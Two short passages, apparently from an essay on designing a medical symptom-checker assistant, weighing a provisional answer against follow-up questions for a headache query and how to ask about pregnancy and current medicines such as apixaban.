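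A provisional answer is probably the best choice for the headache message. The version of SymptomAI that updated its list of diagnoses at every turn was more accurate than the one that let the user lead, so asking questions still helped when the user got early answers. In Sayres and colleagues' first round, nine of ten people answered questions that followed an immediate answer. But a harmless-sounding first guess could reassure someone who should be worried. Putting the question about onset above the painkiller advice should reduce that risk, and keeping the reply short makes the question harder to miss. No trial has compared these three designs by whether people with dangerous symptoms got care in time.

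The assistant can also limit what it asks people to disclose, since some won't want to tell a company that they are pregnant. It can say that ibuprofen is unsuitable in pregnancy, and most users who know they are pregnant can apply that themselves. This works less well for medicines the user already takes, because someone who takes apixaban may not know that it is a blood thinner. Asking what they take is safer.
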